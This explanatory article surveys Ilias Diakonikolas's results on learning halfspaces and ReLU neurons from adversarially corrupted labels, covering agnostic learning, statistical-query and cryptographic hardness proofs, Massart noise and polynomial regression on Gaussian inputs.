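# Ilias Diakonikolas on learning halfspaces and ReLUs from corrupted labels

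## The learning problem and the two standards of success

Ilias Diakonikolas is a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who designs algorithms that learn from corrupted data. He is best known for his work in robust statistics on estimating a high-dimensional distribution when a fixed fraction of the data points may be arbitrary. That work won him the 2024 Grace Murray Hopper Award, according to ACM's *University of Wisconsin Professor Recognized for Breakthrough Techniques in Algorithm Design* (2025). He also studies supervised learning, in which an algorithm receives labeled inputs and must predict the labels of new ones. He and his coauthors have asked how well an efficient algorithm can do this when an adversary has tampered with some of the labels, and have worked out the answer for two of the simplest functions in machine learning, the halfspace and the ReLU neuron.

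Daniel Kane of the University of California, San Diego, co-authored most of the hardness results with Ilias Diakonikolas, some of them also with Nikos Zarifis, Pasin Manurangsi or Lisheng Ren. Zarifis, Vasilis Kontonis and Christos Tzamos worked with Ilias Diakonikolas on learning by gradient descent. Puqian Wang and Jelena Diakonikolas, whose field is large-scale optimisation, later worked with him and Zarifis on algorithms that fit a single neuron.

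Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020) motivate *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* by calling learning from noisy data "a central challenge in machine learning". Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) motivate *Hardness of Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise* with the success of deep learning, which has led theorists to look for algorithms that provably learn neural networks. A single neuron is about the simplest case. In the abstract of an April 2026 talk, posted on Georgia Tech's *SCS Visitor Seminar* page, Diakonikolas calls robustness "a basic requirement for trustworthy machine learning".

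### Halfspaces, neurons and OPT

A halfspace is a classifier that divides the input space with a hyperplane and labels each point by the side it lies on. Given a vector x of d numbers, it computes a weighted sum w·x and outputs +1 if the sum is at least a threshold t and -1 otherwise. For example, a crude spam filter might add to a message's score for each suspicious word and discard the message if its score reaches the threshold. When t = 0, the hyperplane passes through the origin and the halfspace is called homogeneous.

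A ReLU (rectified linear unit) neuron starts from the same weighted sum but outputs max(0, w·x - t), which is zero below the threshold and grows linearly above it. It is the most common unit in modern neural networks. Its outputs are real numbers, so fitting one is a regression problem rather than classification.

The learner draws examples independently from an unknown distribution over pairs (x, y). The distribution of x alone is called the marginal. For a classifier h, the error is the probability that h(x) differs from y on a fresh pair, and OPT is the error of the best halfspace. For ReLUs, the error is the average of (h(x) - y)², and OPT is the error of the best ReLU. Diakonikolas, Kane and Zarifis (2020) set up both problems this way in *Near-Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLUs*, with a Gaussian marginal and the condition that "no assumptions are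 made on the labels y". This condition defines the agnostic model of learning, in which the data need not fit any halfspace or ReLU and the learner only has to compete with the best one.

A proper learner must output a member of the class, here a halfspace or a ReLU. An improper learner may output any efficiently computable function, but its error is still compared with that of the best member of the class. Since improper learners have more freedom, proving that they fail is a stronger result than proving that proper learners fail. If only proper learners fail, the difficulty may come from the required form of the output rather than from prediction itself.

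### Corrupted labels and the agnostic model

The agnostic model covers adversarial label corruption, even though its definition doesn't mention an adversary. Suppose a halfspace f labels every input correctly, and an adversary then flips the labels on a fraction η of the distribution. Now f has error exactly η, so OPT, the error of the best halfspace, is at most η. OPT can be smaller than η because the adversary might flip the labels exactly where f disagrees with another halfspace g. Then g fits the labels perfectly, OPT is 0, and no learner could tell from the data that f gave the correct labels.

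Conversely, any distribution can be described as a halfspace with corrupted labels. Let f be the best halfspace for the distribution, and call a label corrupted if it differs from f(x). A fraction OPT of the labels is then corrupted. The mathematics is the same whether an adversary flipped those labels, an annotator got them wrong, or the true relationship was never linear. For this reason the literature uses "agnostic learning" and "learning with adversarial label noise" for the same problem.

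The learner's error can mean disagreement with the corrupted labels or disagreement with the clean function f. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) draws this distinction explicitly. Diakonikolas and his coauthors measure error against the corrupted labels. A bound on either error gives a bound on the other, because wherever h differs from f, at least one of them must differ from the label. A hypothesis with error at most OPT + ε on the corrupted labels therefore disagrees with f on at most an OPT + ε + η fraction of the inputs, which is at most 2η + ε.

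No deterministic hypothesis can avoid the doubling in general. If two candidate functions disagree only on one input, which has probability 2η, the adversary can flip half of that input's labels and make the data look the same whichever candidate is true. A deterministic hypothesis must assign that input one label, so under one of the two candidates it is wrong with probability 2η. Blanc shows that randomized hypotheses can reduce the error to η.

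For ReLUs, OPT can't be read as a share of flipped labels, because squared loss depends on the size of corruptions as well as their frequency. If an adversary adds 10 to 1% of the labels, the true ReLU's error rises by 0.01 × 100 = 1. Adding 1 to every label raises it by the same amount, whereas adding 1 to 1% of the labels raises it by only 0.01. OPT for a ReLU is therefore a limit on squared distortion, and an adversary who can write arbitrarily large labels can reach it by changing very few of them. A small OPT means that corruptions were rare, slight, or some mixture of the two.

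In all of these settings, the adversary leaves the inputs unchanged. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017) consider a stronger adversary in *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise*. Under "nasty" noise, the adversary inspects the whole sample, removes a fraction of the examples and replaces them with its own, choosing both the inputs and the labels. Even if the clean inputs are Gaussian, the inputs the learner sees may not be, so an algorithm that relies on the shape of the marginal must handle corrupted inputs as well as corrupted labels. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, note that this model is closely related to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in a training set. The results on label noise do not cover that attack unless a further argument extends them.

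Random classification noise is a mild form of corruption that flips each label independently with the same probability, below one half. Blanc and colleagues recall that many efficient algorithms can be adapted to it and still reach any desired accuracy. Adversarial noise is harder to handle because the adversary can choose which labels to corrupt.

### Additive and constant-factor guarantees

The first standard of success is an additive guarantee, which means the algorithm's error is at most OPT + ε, where ε is a margin the user sets. The second is a constant-factor guarantee, which means the error is at most C·OPT + ε for some constant C above 1, often written as O(OPT) + ε.

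Take an invented case in which the best halfspace errs on 2% of the corrupted data, the user sets ε = 1%, and C = 5. The additive guarantee allows 3% error and the constant-factor guarantee 11%. More data and a smaller ε will bring the allowances towards 2% and 10%, and no further. How much the factor hurts depends on how dirty the labels are:

| OPT | Additive guarantee (ε = 1%) | Constant-factor guarantee (C = 5, ε = 1%) |
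|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 3% | 11% |
| 10% | 11% | 51% |

On nearly clean data the two standards hardly differ, but at OPT = 10% the constant-factor guarantee is useless, since random guessing already achieves 50% error. Both guarantees are upper bounds on error, so an algorithm may do better on a particular data set.

The difference between the standards matters because, as far as anyone knows, efficient algorithms cannot always meet the stronger one. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2026), in *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries*, summarize what is known for ReLUs: on Gaussian inputs, efficient algorithms reach O(OPT) + ε while OPT + ε is computationally hard, and with no assumption on the inputs, even a constant-factor approximation is computationally hard. Halfspaces follow the same pattern. Well-behaved distributions are an intermediate case between Gaussian and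 arbitrary inputs. Their two-dimensional projections are neither too concentrated nor too thin near the centre and have controlled tails. They include Gaussian and log-concave distributions (those whose density has a concave logarithm).

### Enough data, too little time

With clean labels, linear programming can learn a halfspace in polynomial time, whatever the distribution of the inputs. Each example requires w·x - t to be positive or negative, depending on its label, which gives a linear inequality in the unknowns w and t, and linear programming finds a solution to all of them. This method fails when labels are corrupted, because typically no choice of w and t satisfies every inequality. The learner then aims to satisfy as many as possible, without being told which to give up.

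About d/ε² examples suffice for the additive guarantee, up to a constant, so lack of data is not the obstacle. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023) recall this bound from standard theory in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*. With that many examples, the fraction of the sample that a halfspace misclassifies is within about ε of its true error, for all halfspaces at once. The halfspace that does best on the sample is therefore nearly the best overall, even if some labels are corrupted.

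The difficulty is finding such a halfspace. With d = 100 and ε = 1%, d/ε² is a million examples, a modest data set. But halfspaces can split a million points in 100 dimensions in more than 10^400 different ways, and brute force would have to compare them all. Blanc and colleagues conclude more generally that adversarial noise in supervised learning affects computing time but not sample size. The hardness results in this area therefore apply only to efficient algorithms, those whose running time grows at most polynomially in d and 1/ε.

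### Two kinds of evidence for hardness

No one can yet prove that problems of this kind have no efficient algorithm. Researchers usually prove NP-hardness instead, and such results rule out proper learners for a single neuron on arbitrary inputs. For improper learners, Diakonikolas and colleagues explain in their 2022 paper that a standard NP-hardness proof would imply a collapse of the polynomial hierarchy, which complexity theorists think very unlikely. So researchers either restrict the algorithms they consider or assume that some other problem is hard on average.

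The usual restriction is the Statistical Query (SQ) model, which Michael Kearns introduced. An SQ algorithm submits a function q(x, y) with values between -1 and 1 to an oracle, which returns a number within a tolerance τ of the average of q over the distribution. The algorithm never sees individual examples, and the oracle may return any number within the tolerance, including the least helpful one. Averaging q over about 1/τ² examples estimates its mean to within τ, so a small tolerance corresponds to a large sample, and the number of queries corresponds to running time. An SQ lower bound is typically a proof that an algorithm needs either a huge number of queries or at least one query with very small tolerance.

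Such bounds are unconditional, and parity functions are the classic example of why they can be proved. Let the inputs be d random bits, and let the label record whether a hidden subset of those bits contains an odd number of ones. There are 2^d such functions, and no two of them are correlated. The squared correlations of a bounded query with all of them add up to at most 1, so the query can have correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² of them. For the rest, the oracle may answer as if the labels were coin tosses. Each query may therefore rule out at most 1/τ² of the 2^d candidates, so a learner needs exponentially many queries or exponentially small tolerance, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states.

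Yet parities are easy to learn when the labels have no noise. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, recovers the subset from slightly more than d examples. This method needs the exact values of individual examples, which the SQ model does not provide. An SQ lower bound can therefore hold for a problem that other algorithms solve quickly.

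The SQ class includes spectral methods, moment methods and many forms of local search. Diakonikolas and colleagues observed in 2020 that every known algorithm with a non-trivial guarantee for agnostic halfspaces or ReLUs on Gaussian inputs belongs to the class or can easily be adapted to it. The known exceptions, Gaussian elimination and the LLL lattice algorithm, exploit exact algebraic structure and break down under slight noise, according to *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021). Because the problem here involves noisy labels, SQ lower bounds are decent evidence of hardness, though they don't rule out an efficient algorithm that nobody has thought of.

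A reduction covers that case too. It turns instances of a problem believed to be hard into data for the learner, so that any efficient learner, whatever its design, would solve the hard problem. Diakonikolas and colleagues use a reduction in their 2023 paper and call this approach "arguably more convincing" than a bound on a restricted class of algorithms. They start from Learning with Errors (LWE). The solver receives vectors x of whole numbers modulo q, each with a number y, and must tell whether the y's are random or whether y = x·s plus a little noise for some hidden vector s. Gaussian elimination would solve the problem if there were no noise, but no efficient method is known for the noisy version, and much of lattice-based cryptography assumes that none exists. Nobody has proved that assumption. An efficient algorithm for LWE would leave every conclusion that depends on it unsupported,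 but would not affect the SQ bounds.

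## Hardness when nothing is assumed about the inputs

If the inputs may follow any distribution, a little adversarial label noise makes halfspaces nearly unlearnable. Getting 50% of the labels right is trivial, since any hyperplane works if one chooses the better of the two ways to label its sides. In *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces*, Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues (2006) proved that even if some halfspace classifies 99% of the examples correctly, it is NP-hard for a proper learner to find a halfspace that gets 51% right. The same holds with any constant below 100% in place of 99% and any constant above 50% in place of 51%. Guruswami and Raghavendra proved this independently, even for inputs made up only of zeros and ones.

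The proof starts with systems of linear equations. Feldman and colleagues show that even when some solution satisfies nearly all the equations, it is hard to find one that satisfies more than a tiny fraction. They then replace each equation with two inequalities that confine a weighted sum to a narrow band. A candidate whose sum falls outside the band still satisfies one of the two inequalities, so a bad candidate satisfies about half of all the inequalities, no better than guessing.

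This argument works only if the learner outputs a halfspace, because the weights of that halfspace solve the equations. An improper learner may return some other program that has no such weights. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao, in *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions*, proved that a large class of reductions cannot extend NP-hardness to improper learners unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

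Hardness for improper learners therefore rests on other assumptions. Feldman and colleagues based one such result on the security of a lattice cryptosystem, but it applies only when the noise rate is very close to one half. Later results ruled out matching OPT exactly but left open whether an efficient learner could come within a factor of 1.001. Daniely (2015), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, showed that none can, assuming that a problem about random parity constraints (random K-XOR, described below) is hard. Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error below 1/2 - 1/n^c, for any fixed c, where n is the number of inputs, even when OPT is an arbitrarily small constant. The best algorithms Daniely cites beat guessing only when OPT is below about log(n)/n, which is roughly 0.7% for n = 1,000.

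Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, reached the same conclusion from a different assumption. An efficient learner that did slightly better than guessing would solve even the hardest instances of certain lattice problems, on which much cryptography depends. In Tiegel's construction, the positive examples lie in thin parallel layers and the negative examples lie in the gaps between them. If the lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can tell either set from Gaussian noise unless it is given the direction of the layers. Yet a polynomial that changes sign between layers separates the two sets almost perfectly, and treating each monomial as a separate input turns this polynomial into a halfspace. *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (November 2026) still cited these results for the hardness of doing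 even slightly better than guessing.

### From a hidden parity to a neuron

In their 2022 paper on single neurons, Diakonikolas and colleagues also turned monomials into inputs to show that even improper learners cannot come within a constant factor of OPT. The proof starts from a hidden parity, this time on K of n random bits. Each bit is +1 or -1, and the label is the product of the K bits. To distinguish these labels from coin tosses, an SQ algorithm needs n^Ω(K) queries or a tolerance of n^-Ω(K), where Ω(K) means at least a constant times K. The rest of the proof rewrites this parity as a neuron.

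The product depends only on the sum s of the K bits, because s determines how many of them are -1. As s rises in steps of 2, the product alternates between +1 and -1. A polynomial in s can match these alternations, but its degree grows with their number. Because s is rarely far from zero, Diakonikolas and colleagues truncate the parity. The truncated function equals the parity when s is between -2t and 2t, and equals -1 otherwise. With K = 10,000 and t = K^(3/4) = 1,000, this window extends twenty standard deviations on each side of zero but contains only a fifth of the values s can take.

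Four hidden bits and a window from -2 to 2 are enough to show the remaining steps. Let the label be 1 if the product is +1 and 0 if it is -1. A sum of 0 then gives the label 1, and a sum of 2 or -2 gives the label 0. The polynomial p = 1 - s²/4 takes exactly these values. Outside the window, at s = 4 or -4, it equals -3, which the ReLU turns into 0. So ReLU(p) is the truncated parity. Expanding s² gives

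p = -½(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ + x₂x₄ + x₃x₄).

If the learner's inputs are all pairwise products of the n bits, then p is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weight -½ on six products and 0 on the rest, so ReLU(p) is a single neuron.

The label noise comes from the truncation. If all four bits are equal, their product is +1 and the label is 1, but the neuron outputs 0. This happens for 2 of the 16 settings of the bits, so the neuron's squared loss is 1/8. The labels count as noisy only because they disagree with the neuron, not because anyone flipped them. The polynomial approximation adds a little more error for a sigmoid, which approaches its limits without reaching them, but none for a ReLU.

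With larger K, the polynomial has degree of order t and falls to minus infinity on both sides of the window. The sum leaves the window with probability about exp(-t²/K), up to constants in the exponent, so with t = K^(3/4) the noise can be made arbitrarily small by increasing K. But the number of inputs grows from n to N = n^O(t), one for each monomial, and the hardness must be measured in terms of N. The bound n^Ω(K) is N raised to a power of order K/t = K^(1/4), so it exceeds every polynomial in N only if K grows with n. Without the truncation, the degree would be about K and the exponent would stay constant even as K grew.

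Diakonikolas and colleagues take K to be a constant times log n, which grows fast enough but still keeps the sum of the neuron's absolute weights at O(N). With weights this small, polynomially many examples are enough to determine a good neuron, so the obstacle is again computing time.

To see why this rules out a constant factor, suppose K is large enough that some ReLU has loss at most 0.001 on the parity data. If the labels are instead coin tosses, the best prediction is ½ everywhere, which has loss 0.25. A learner that comes within a factor of 100 of OPT, with ε = 0.05, has loss at most 0.15 on the parity data and at least 0.25 on the coin tosses. Measuring its loss on fresh data would therefore distinguish the two cases, contradicting the parity bound. The same argument works for a factor of 10,000 if the parity has less truncation noise.

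The resulting theorem is that, for every constant C, an SQ algorithm with error C·OPT + ε needs either more than polynomially many queries or a tolerance smaller than any inverse polynomial. It covers every non-constant activation that has a finite limit on at least one side, including the ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, ELU, Swish and Mish. The limit is needed because a polynomial cannot stay flat outside the window, so the activation has to flatten it. The identity function has no such limit, and fitting it is ordinary linear regression, which is easy. Diakonikolas and colleagues leave open exactly which activations are hard.

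The N inputs in this proof are all products of the same n bits, which would rarely be true of ordinary measurements. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every input distribution, but it does not rule out algorithms that exploit the shape of a particular one.

### Random K-XOR formulas

Under an assumption about noisy parities, the second theorem in the 2022 paper covers all polynomial-time algorithms, including methods such as Gaussian elimination that the SQ theorem does not cover.

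A K-XOR formula is a list of m constraints on n unknown bits, each specifying the product of K of the bits, some of them possibly negated. In a random formula with many constraints, even the best assignment satisfies only about half. The assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell a random formula from one in which some assignment satisfies a 1 - η fraction of the constraints. This is assumed for some noise rate η below one half and every large enough constant K, when m is about n^(b√K log K) for some constant b. The best efficient algorithm that Diakonikolas and colleagues cite needs about n^(K/2) constraints, which is far more when K is large.

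In this reduction, each constraint becomes part of a training example, and the unknown assignment supplies the neuron's weights. The truncation and the polynomial work much as before. Because the noise rate η is a fixed constant, using one constraint per example would rule out only some approximation factors. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore bundle several constraints into each example and label it with their majority value. If 10% of the constraints fail independently, the majority of nine fails less than 0.1% of the time. Larger bundles make OPT as small as needed, which rules out every constant factor. A stronger version of the assumption also rules out factors that grow slowly with the dimension.

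Daniely, who first used the assumption for halfspaces, recounts that an earlier and more general assumption of this type lasted about a year before Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer refuted it. There is more evidence for the K-XOR version, because several large families of algorithms provably fail on it, including sum-of-squares relaxations, the strongest standard hierarchy of convex relaxations. The SQ theorem would hold even if the K-XOR assumption were false. In June 2026, Diakonikolas and colleagues still cited the 2022 paper as a reason to study ReLUs on structured inputs.

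### Massart noise, a weaker adversary

These results arguably give the adversary too much power. In the parity construction, noise is rare, but the label always disagrees with the neuron's output when the sum falls outside the window and the product is +1. This cannot happen under Massart noise, where the adversary may choose a different error probability for each input, but none may exceed some η < 1/2. The correct label is therefore the more likely one at every point.

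This restriction makes halfspaces easier to learn. It was long unknown whether an efficient algorithm could achieve even 49% error under 1% Massart noise (*Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, 2020). Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos gave a polynomial-time algorithm with error η + ε on any input distribution (*Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, 2019).

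Their algorithm minimises a surrogate loss, a function that is easier to minimise than the number of mistakes. At a point x, its average value is

(err(x) - λ)·|w·x|,

where err(x) is the probability that the label at x disagrees with the halfspace defined by w, and λ is a number slightly above η. The true halfspace has err(x) ≤ η everywhere, so its surrogate loss is negative, and the minimiser's must be negative too. This is possible only if, beyond some distance from the minimiser's hyperplane, its error averages less than λ. The algorithm classifies the points beyond that distance, sets them aside and repeats the process on the rest. The output is a list of halfspaces to apply in order, which makes the learner improper. Minimising a single convex surrogate over the whole space does not work: Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that for any such surrogate there are cases where the result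 is hardly better than guessing.

An error of η can still be far above OPT. Suppose the adversary corrupts labels with probability 30% in a region containing 1% of the inputs, and nowhere else. OPT is then at most 0.3%, but the algorithm guarantees only 30% + ε. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) showed that if LWE is hard even for subexponential-time algorithms, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error below some constant times η, even when OPT tends to zero as the dimension grows. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error within a constant factor of OPT under Massart noise either.

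In *ReLU Regression with Massart Noise*, Diakonikolas, Park and Tzamos (2021) recovered the true weights of a ReLU exactly, even though the adversary may replace a corrupted label with any number. They minimise absolute error instead of squared error. If the same input came up many times, more than half of its labels would be correct, so the median label would be correct, but a few huge corruptions could shift the mean by any amount. Their algorithm also repeatedly rescales the inputs so that a few distant points cannot outweigh the others.

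Exact recovery requires every halfspace through the origin to contain a non-negligible share of the inputs, and those inputs must not almost all lie on one hyperplane. Some such condition is necessary because if w·x is negative for every input, the ReLU outputs only zeros, and no amount of data can distinguish w from 2w. The condition even rules out the usual way of giving a neuron a threshold, which is to add a constant coordinate of 1 to every input, because the halfspace where that coordinate is negative contains no inputs.

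Predicting well doesn't necessarily require recovering the weights, but the 2021 paper conjectured that it is still hard in general. *SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Single Neurons with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) confirmed the conjecture for SQ algorithms. It showed that no efficient SQ algorithm comes within any constant factor of OPT when η = 1/3 and the inputs are arbitrary. The construction again hides a set of bits and turns monomials into inputs, but it uses whether the sum of the hidden bits is a multiple of a chosen number instead of parity. Weakening the adversary is not enough to make neurons learnable on arbitrary inputs, at least for SQ algorithms.

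### What a margin buys

A margin is a modest assumption about the inputs. After the inputs are scaled to lie within distance 1 of the origin, a point counts as an error for the best halfspace if it is misclassified or lies within γ of the hyperplane. The learner's error is compared with the resulting larger benchmark, OPT_γ, which is small only if some halfspace correctly classifies most of the points and they lie more than γ from its hyperplane.

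Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2019) gave a proper learner with error at most 1.01·OPT_γ + ε in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin*. It runs in time about 2^(1/γ²) · poly(d/ε). The margin forces the best weight vector to lie partly along the few directions in which the data vary most, so the algorithm can search those directions exhaustively. It then repeats the search on the points it still misclassifies.

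For a fixed margin, a learner can achieve a constant factor in polynomial time. But the polynomial's exponent, 1/γ², is 25 at γ = 0.2 and 100 at γ = 0.1. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that proper learners can hardly improve on this exponent, assuming that the satisfiability problem 3SAT takes exponential time. The improper learners they compare with reduce the exponent to about 1/γ, but the number of examples they need is also exponential in 1/γ. If the margin may shrink polynomially as the dimension grows, Daniely's hardness result applies again, and under the K-XOR assumption no efficient learner does noticeably better than guessing.

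## Hardness of matching the best fit on Gaussian inputs

When the coordinates of x are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, a known algorithm achieves the additive guarantee of error OPT + ε for halfspaces. For any fixed ε, it runs in time polynomial in the dimension d. But the degree of that polynomial grows quickly as ε shrinks, so the running time is not polynomial in 1/ε. Diakonikolas and his coauthors have given strong evidence that no algorithm can avoid this growth.

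### Polynomial L1 regression

The algorithm, L1 regression, is due to Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio. It fits a polynomial P of degree k to the labels by minimising the average of |P(x) - y|. It then predicts +1 where P(x) exceeds some threshold and -1 elsewhere. P has about d^k coefficients, and linear programming finds good ones in time d^O(k).

*Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* gives a short version of the argument that this reaches OPT + ε. Let f be the best halfspace, and suppose some polynomial q of degree k differs from f by at most ε on average. Since f differs from the label by 2 on a fraction OPT of the points and by 0 on the rest, q differs from the label by at most 2·OPT + ε on average, and the fitted P does at least as well as q.

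If the threshold is drawn at random between -1 and 1, a prediction with y = +1 and P(x) = 0.4 is wrong only when the threshold lands above 0.4. This happens with probability 0.3, half the distance between P(x) and y. Averaged over thresholds, the error is therefore at most half of 2·OPT + ε, which is OPT + ε/2. At least one threshold does no worse than the average, and the algorithm can find a good one by trying a grid of them on fresh data. The choice of absolute error matters because algorithms that minimise squared error guarantee only O(OPT) + ε, as Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer (2026) point out in *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area*.

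The running time of L1 regression depends on the degree a polynomial needs to approximate a sudden jump from -1 to +1. Kalai and his coauthors showed that degree 1/ε⁴ is enough, up to a constant. In 2010 Diakonikolas and others lowered this to 1/ε², which is the best possible. L1 regression therefore learns halfspaces on Gaussian inputs in time d^O(1/ε²). It also works for log-concave inputs, but the known bound on the degree is then exponential in 1/ε.

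In early 2020 the best lower bound was far below L1 regression's running time of d^O(1/ε²). Klivans and Kothari had shown that the problem takes time d^Ω(log(1/ε)) if sparse parities with noise are as hard to learn as believed. At ε = 1%, 1/ε² is 10,000 while log(1/ε) is about 5. Constants aside, nobody could rule out an algorithm that ran in time d^5 where L1 regression needed d^10,000. A sharper analysis of Klivans and Kothari's examples could not have closed the gap, because an algorithm solves those examples in time d^O(log(1/ε)).

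### Hiding stripes in a Gaussian

In their 2020 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues raised the lower bound for SQ algorithms to d^Ω(1/ε). In their construction, the label of x depends only on z = v·x, its position along a hidden unit vector v. The labels alternate between +1 and -1 on successive intervals of z.

An example with three stripes is enough to show the idea. The label y is +1 if |z| is below 0.6745 and -1 otherwise. Half of a Gaussian lies within 0.6745 of its centre, so the average of y is zero. By symmetry, the average of y·x is zero too. A learner that checks only how often +1 occurs and how the label correlates with each coordinate therefore cannot distinguish these labels from coin tosses. Yet the halfspace that outputs +1 when z > -0.6745 is wrong only where z > 0.6745, which is 25% of the points.

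However, squares reveal the direction v. The points labeled +1 all lie in the middle stripe, so their variance along v is only about 0.14, compared with 1 in every perpendicular direction. Principal component analysis, a standard way to find directions of unusual variance, would recover v.

With a fourth stripe, the variance no longer reveals v either. The boundaries are at -1.177, 0 and 1.177, and the stripes are labeled +1, -1, +1, -1 from left to right. The averages of y, y·z and y·z² are then all zero, and the halfspace z > 0 errs on only 24% of the points. The average of y·z³ is not zero, so a learner that uses it can find v.

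For any k, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that some arrangement of at most k+1 stripes makes the averages of y, y·z, and so on up to y·z^(k-1) all zero. They start with many very thin stripes, whose positive and negative contributions almost cancel. They then slide the boundaries between stripes while keeping the k averages fixed, which is possible as long as there are more than k boundaries. When two boundaries meet or one runs off to infinity, at least one stripe disappears, and they repeat the process until at most k+1 are left. The averages are still only almost zero at this point, so they use a limiting argument to get exactly zero.

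Some halfspace must still do better than guessing. Define the correlation of two ±1 functions as the average of their product, so that the error of a halfspace is (1 - correlation)/2. Among k+1 stripes, at least one contains a 1/(k+1) share of the points. Moving the boundary of a halfspace from one edge of this stripe to the other changes its correlation with the labels by at least 2/(k+1). At one of the two edges the correlation is therefore at least 1/(k+1) in size, and if it is negative, one can reverse the halfspace. Diakonikolas and colleagues use the slightly weaker figure 1/(2k), which puts OPT at 1/2 - 1/(4k) or below. (Their proof has 1/2 - 1/(2k) at this step, a slip that changes only a constant.)

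It remains to show that an SQ algorithm can't find v. If u and v are two candidate directions, their labels have correlation at most about |u·v|^k, because the first k averages are zero. In high dimensions, there are exponentially many directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another, with |u·v| not much above 1/√d. With d = 10,000 and k = 4, the correlation is about 0.01⁴, or one in a hundred million. The counting argument for parities then applies, since each query can rule out only a few candidates. To do noticeably better than guessing, an SQ algorithm needs d^Ω(k) queries or a tolerance of d^-Ω(k).

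A learner that achieves error OPT + ε with ε = 1/(8k) must do better than guessing on these labels, so it needs either d^Ω(1/ε) queries or correspondingly small tolerance. The bound holds for every ε down to a small inverse power of d and applies to improper learners.

In these examples OPT is close to one half, so an algorithm could achieve error 2·OPT + ε by guessing labels at random. The lower bound is therefore compatible with efficient constant-factor algorithms, but it suggests that the running time of algorithms with error (1+γ)OPT + ε must grow sharply as γ shrinks.

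For ReLUs, Diakonikolas and colleagues build similar stripes that correlate with a ReLU instead of a halfspace. The correlation falls off as some power of k, which gives a bound of d^((1/ε)^c) for a small constant c. This bound is weaker than the one for halfspaces, but it still rules out SQ algorithms whose exponent grows only like a power of log(1/ε).

Goel, Gollakota and Klivans (2020), in *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients*, independently and concurrently proved similar bounds by a different method. They show that an agnostic learner for single neurons can be called repeatedly to learn a two-layer network, with each call adding a neuron that reduces the remaining error. Earlier work had shown that such networks are hard for SQ algorithms to learn, so learning single neurons agnostically must be hard too. Their argument covers every activation that is not a polynomial.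 At comparable query tolerance, their lower bound on the number of queries is exponential in a fixed power of d, while the striped proof gives only d^poly(1/ε).

### Closing the gap for SQ algorithms

For halfspaces, a gap remained between 1/ε and 1/ε² in the exponent. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021) closed it in *The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals* by searching for the best possible hard instance instead of constructing one by hand.

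They allow the label to be random, with an average g(z) between -1 and 1, so that g(z) = 0.2 means a 60% chance of +1. They want the averages of g(z)·z^t to vanish for all t below k, and they want g to correlate with a given halfspace as strongly as possible. Both requirements are linear in g, so this is a linear program with infinitely many variables. Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program whose solution limits the value the original can reach. The dual problem here is to find a polynomial of degree below k that approximates the halfspace in average absolute error. If no such polynomial comes within 2ε, some g with vanishing averages has correlation at least 2ε with the halfspace.

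The polynomial in the dual is the same one that L1 regression needs. If it exists, regression succeeds; otherwise, there are labels that no efficient SQ algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. Since approximating a halfspace takes degree of order 1/ε², an SQ algorithm needs either a number of queries exponential in some power of d or a tolerance of d^-Ω(1/ε²). L1 regression is therefore optimal among SQ algorithms, up to a constant in the exponent. The best labels with k vanishing averages have a correlation of order 1/√k with a halfspace, whereas the stripes guaranteed only 1/k. For k = 10,000, 1/√k is 1% and 1/k is 0.01%.

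For ReLUs, Diakonikolas and colleagues raised the lower bound to d^Ω(1/ε), with error measured as the square root of the mean squared error. The best previous exponent was of order (1/ε)^(1/36). Polynomial regression with squared error takes time d^O(1/ε^(4/3)), so a small gap remains. The gap closes for algorithms that use the labels only through their correlations with functions of x, such as gradient descent on squared error, because the exponent 1/ε^(4/3) is also a lower bound for them.

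### From LWE to striped labels

Diakonikolas and colleagues use a simpler set of stripes in their 2023 paper's reduction from LWE, which also covers algorithms outside the SQ class. They label each input x with (-1)^⌊x·s⌋, where s is a hidden vector and ⌊x·s⌋ is x·s rounded down to an integer. The label is +1 if x·s lies between 0 and 1, -1 if it lies between 1 and 2, and so on. Since x·s has standard deviation |s|, each stripe is 1/|s| standard deviations wide, so a longer s gives thinner stripes.

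These labels come from LWE. In a continuous version of the problem, each x is Gaussian and comes with a number that is either random or equal to x·s plus a little noise, for a hidden s, reduced modulo a fixed period that we can scale to 2. The reduction keeps x and replaces the number with +1 if it lies in the lower half of the period and -1 if it lies in the upper half. Random numbers become random labels, while numbers generated from s become striped labels, except for a few points near the edges of stripes whose labels the noise flips. A learner that beats guessing on the striped labels would therefore distinguish the two cases and solve LWE.

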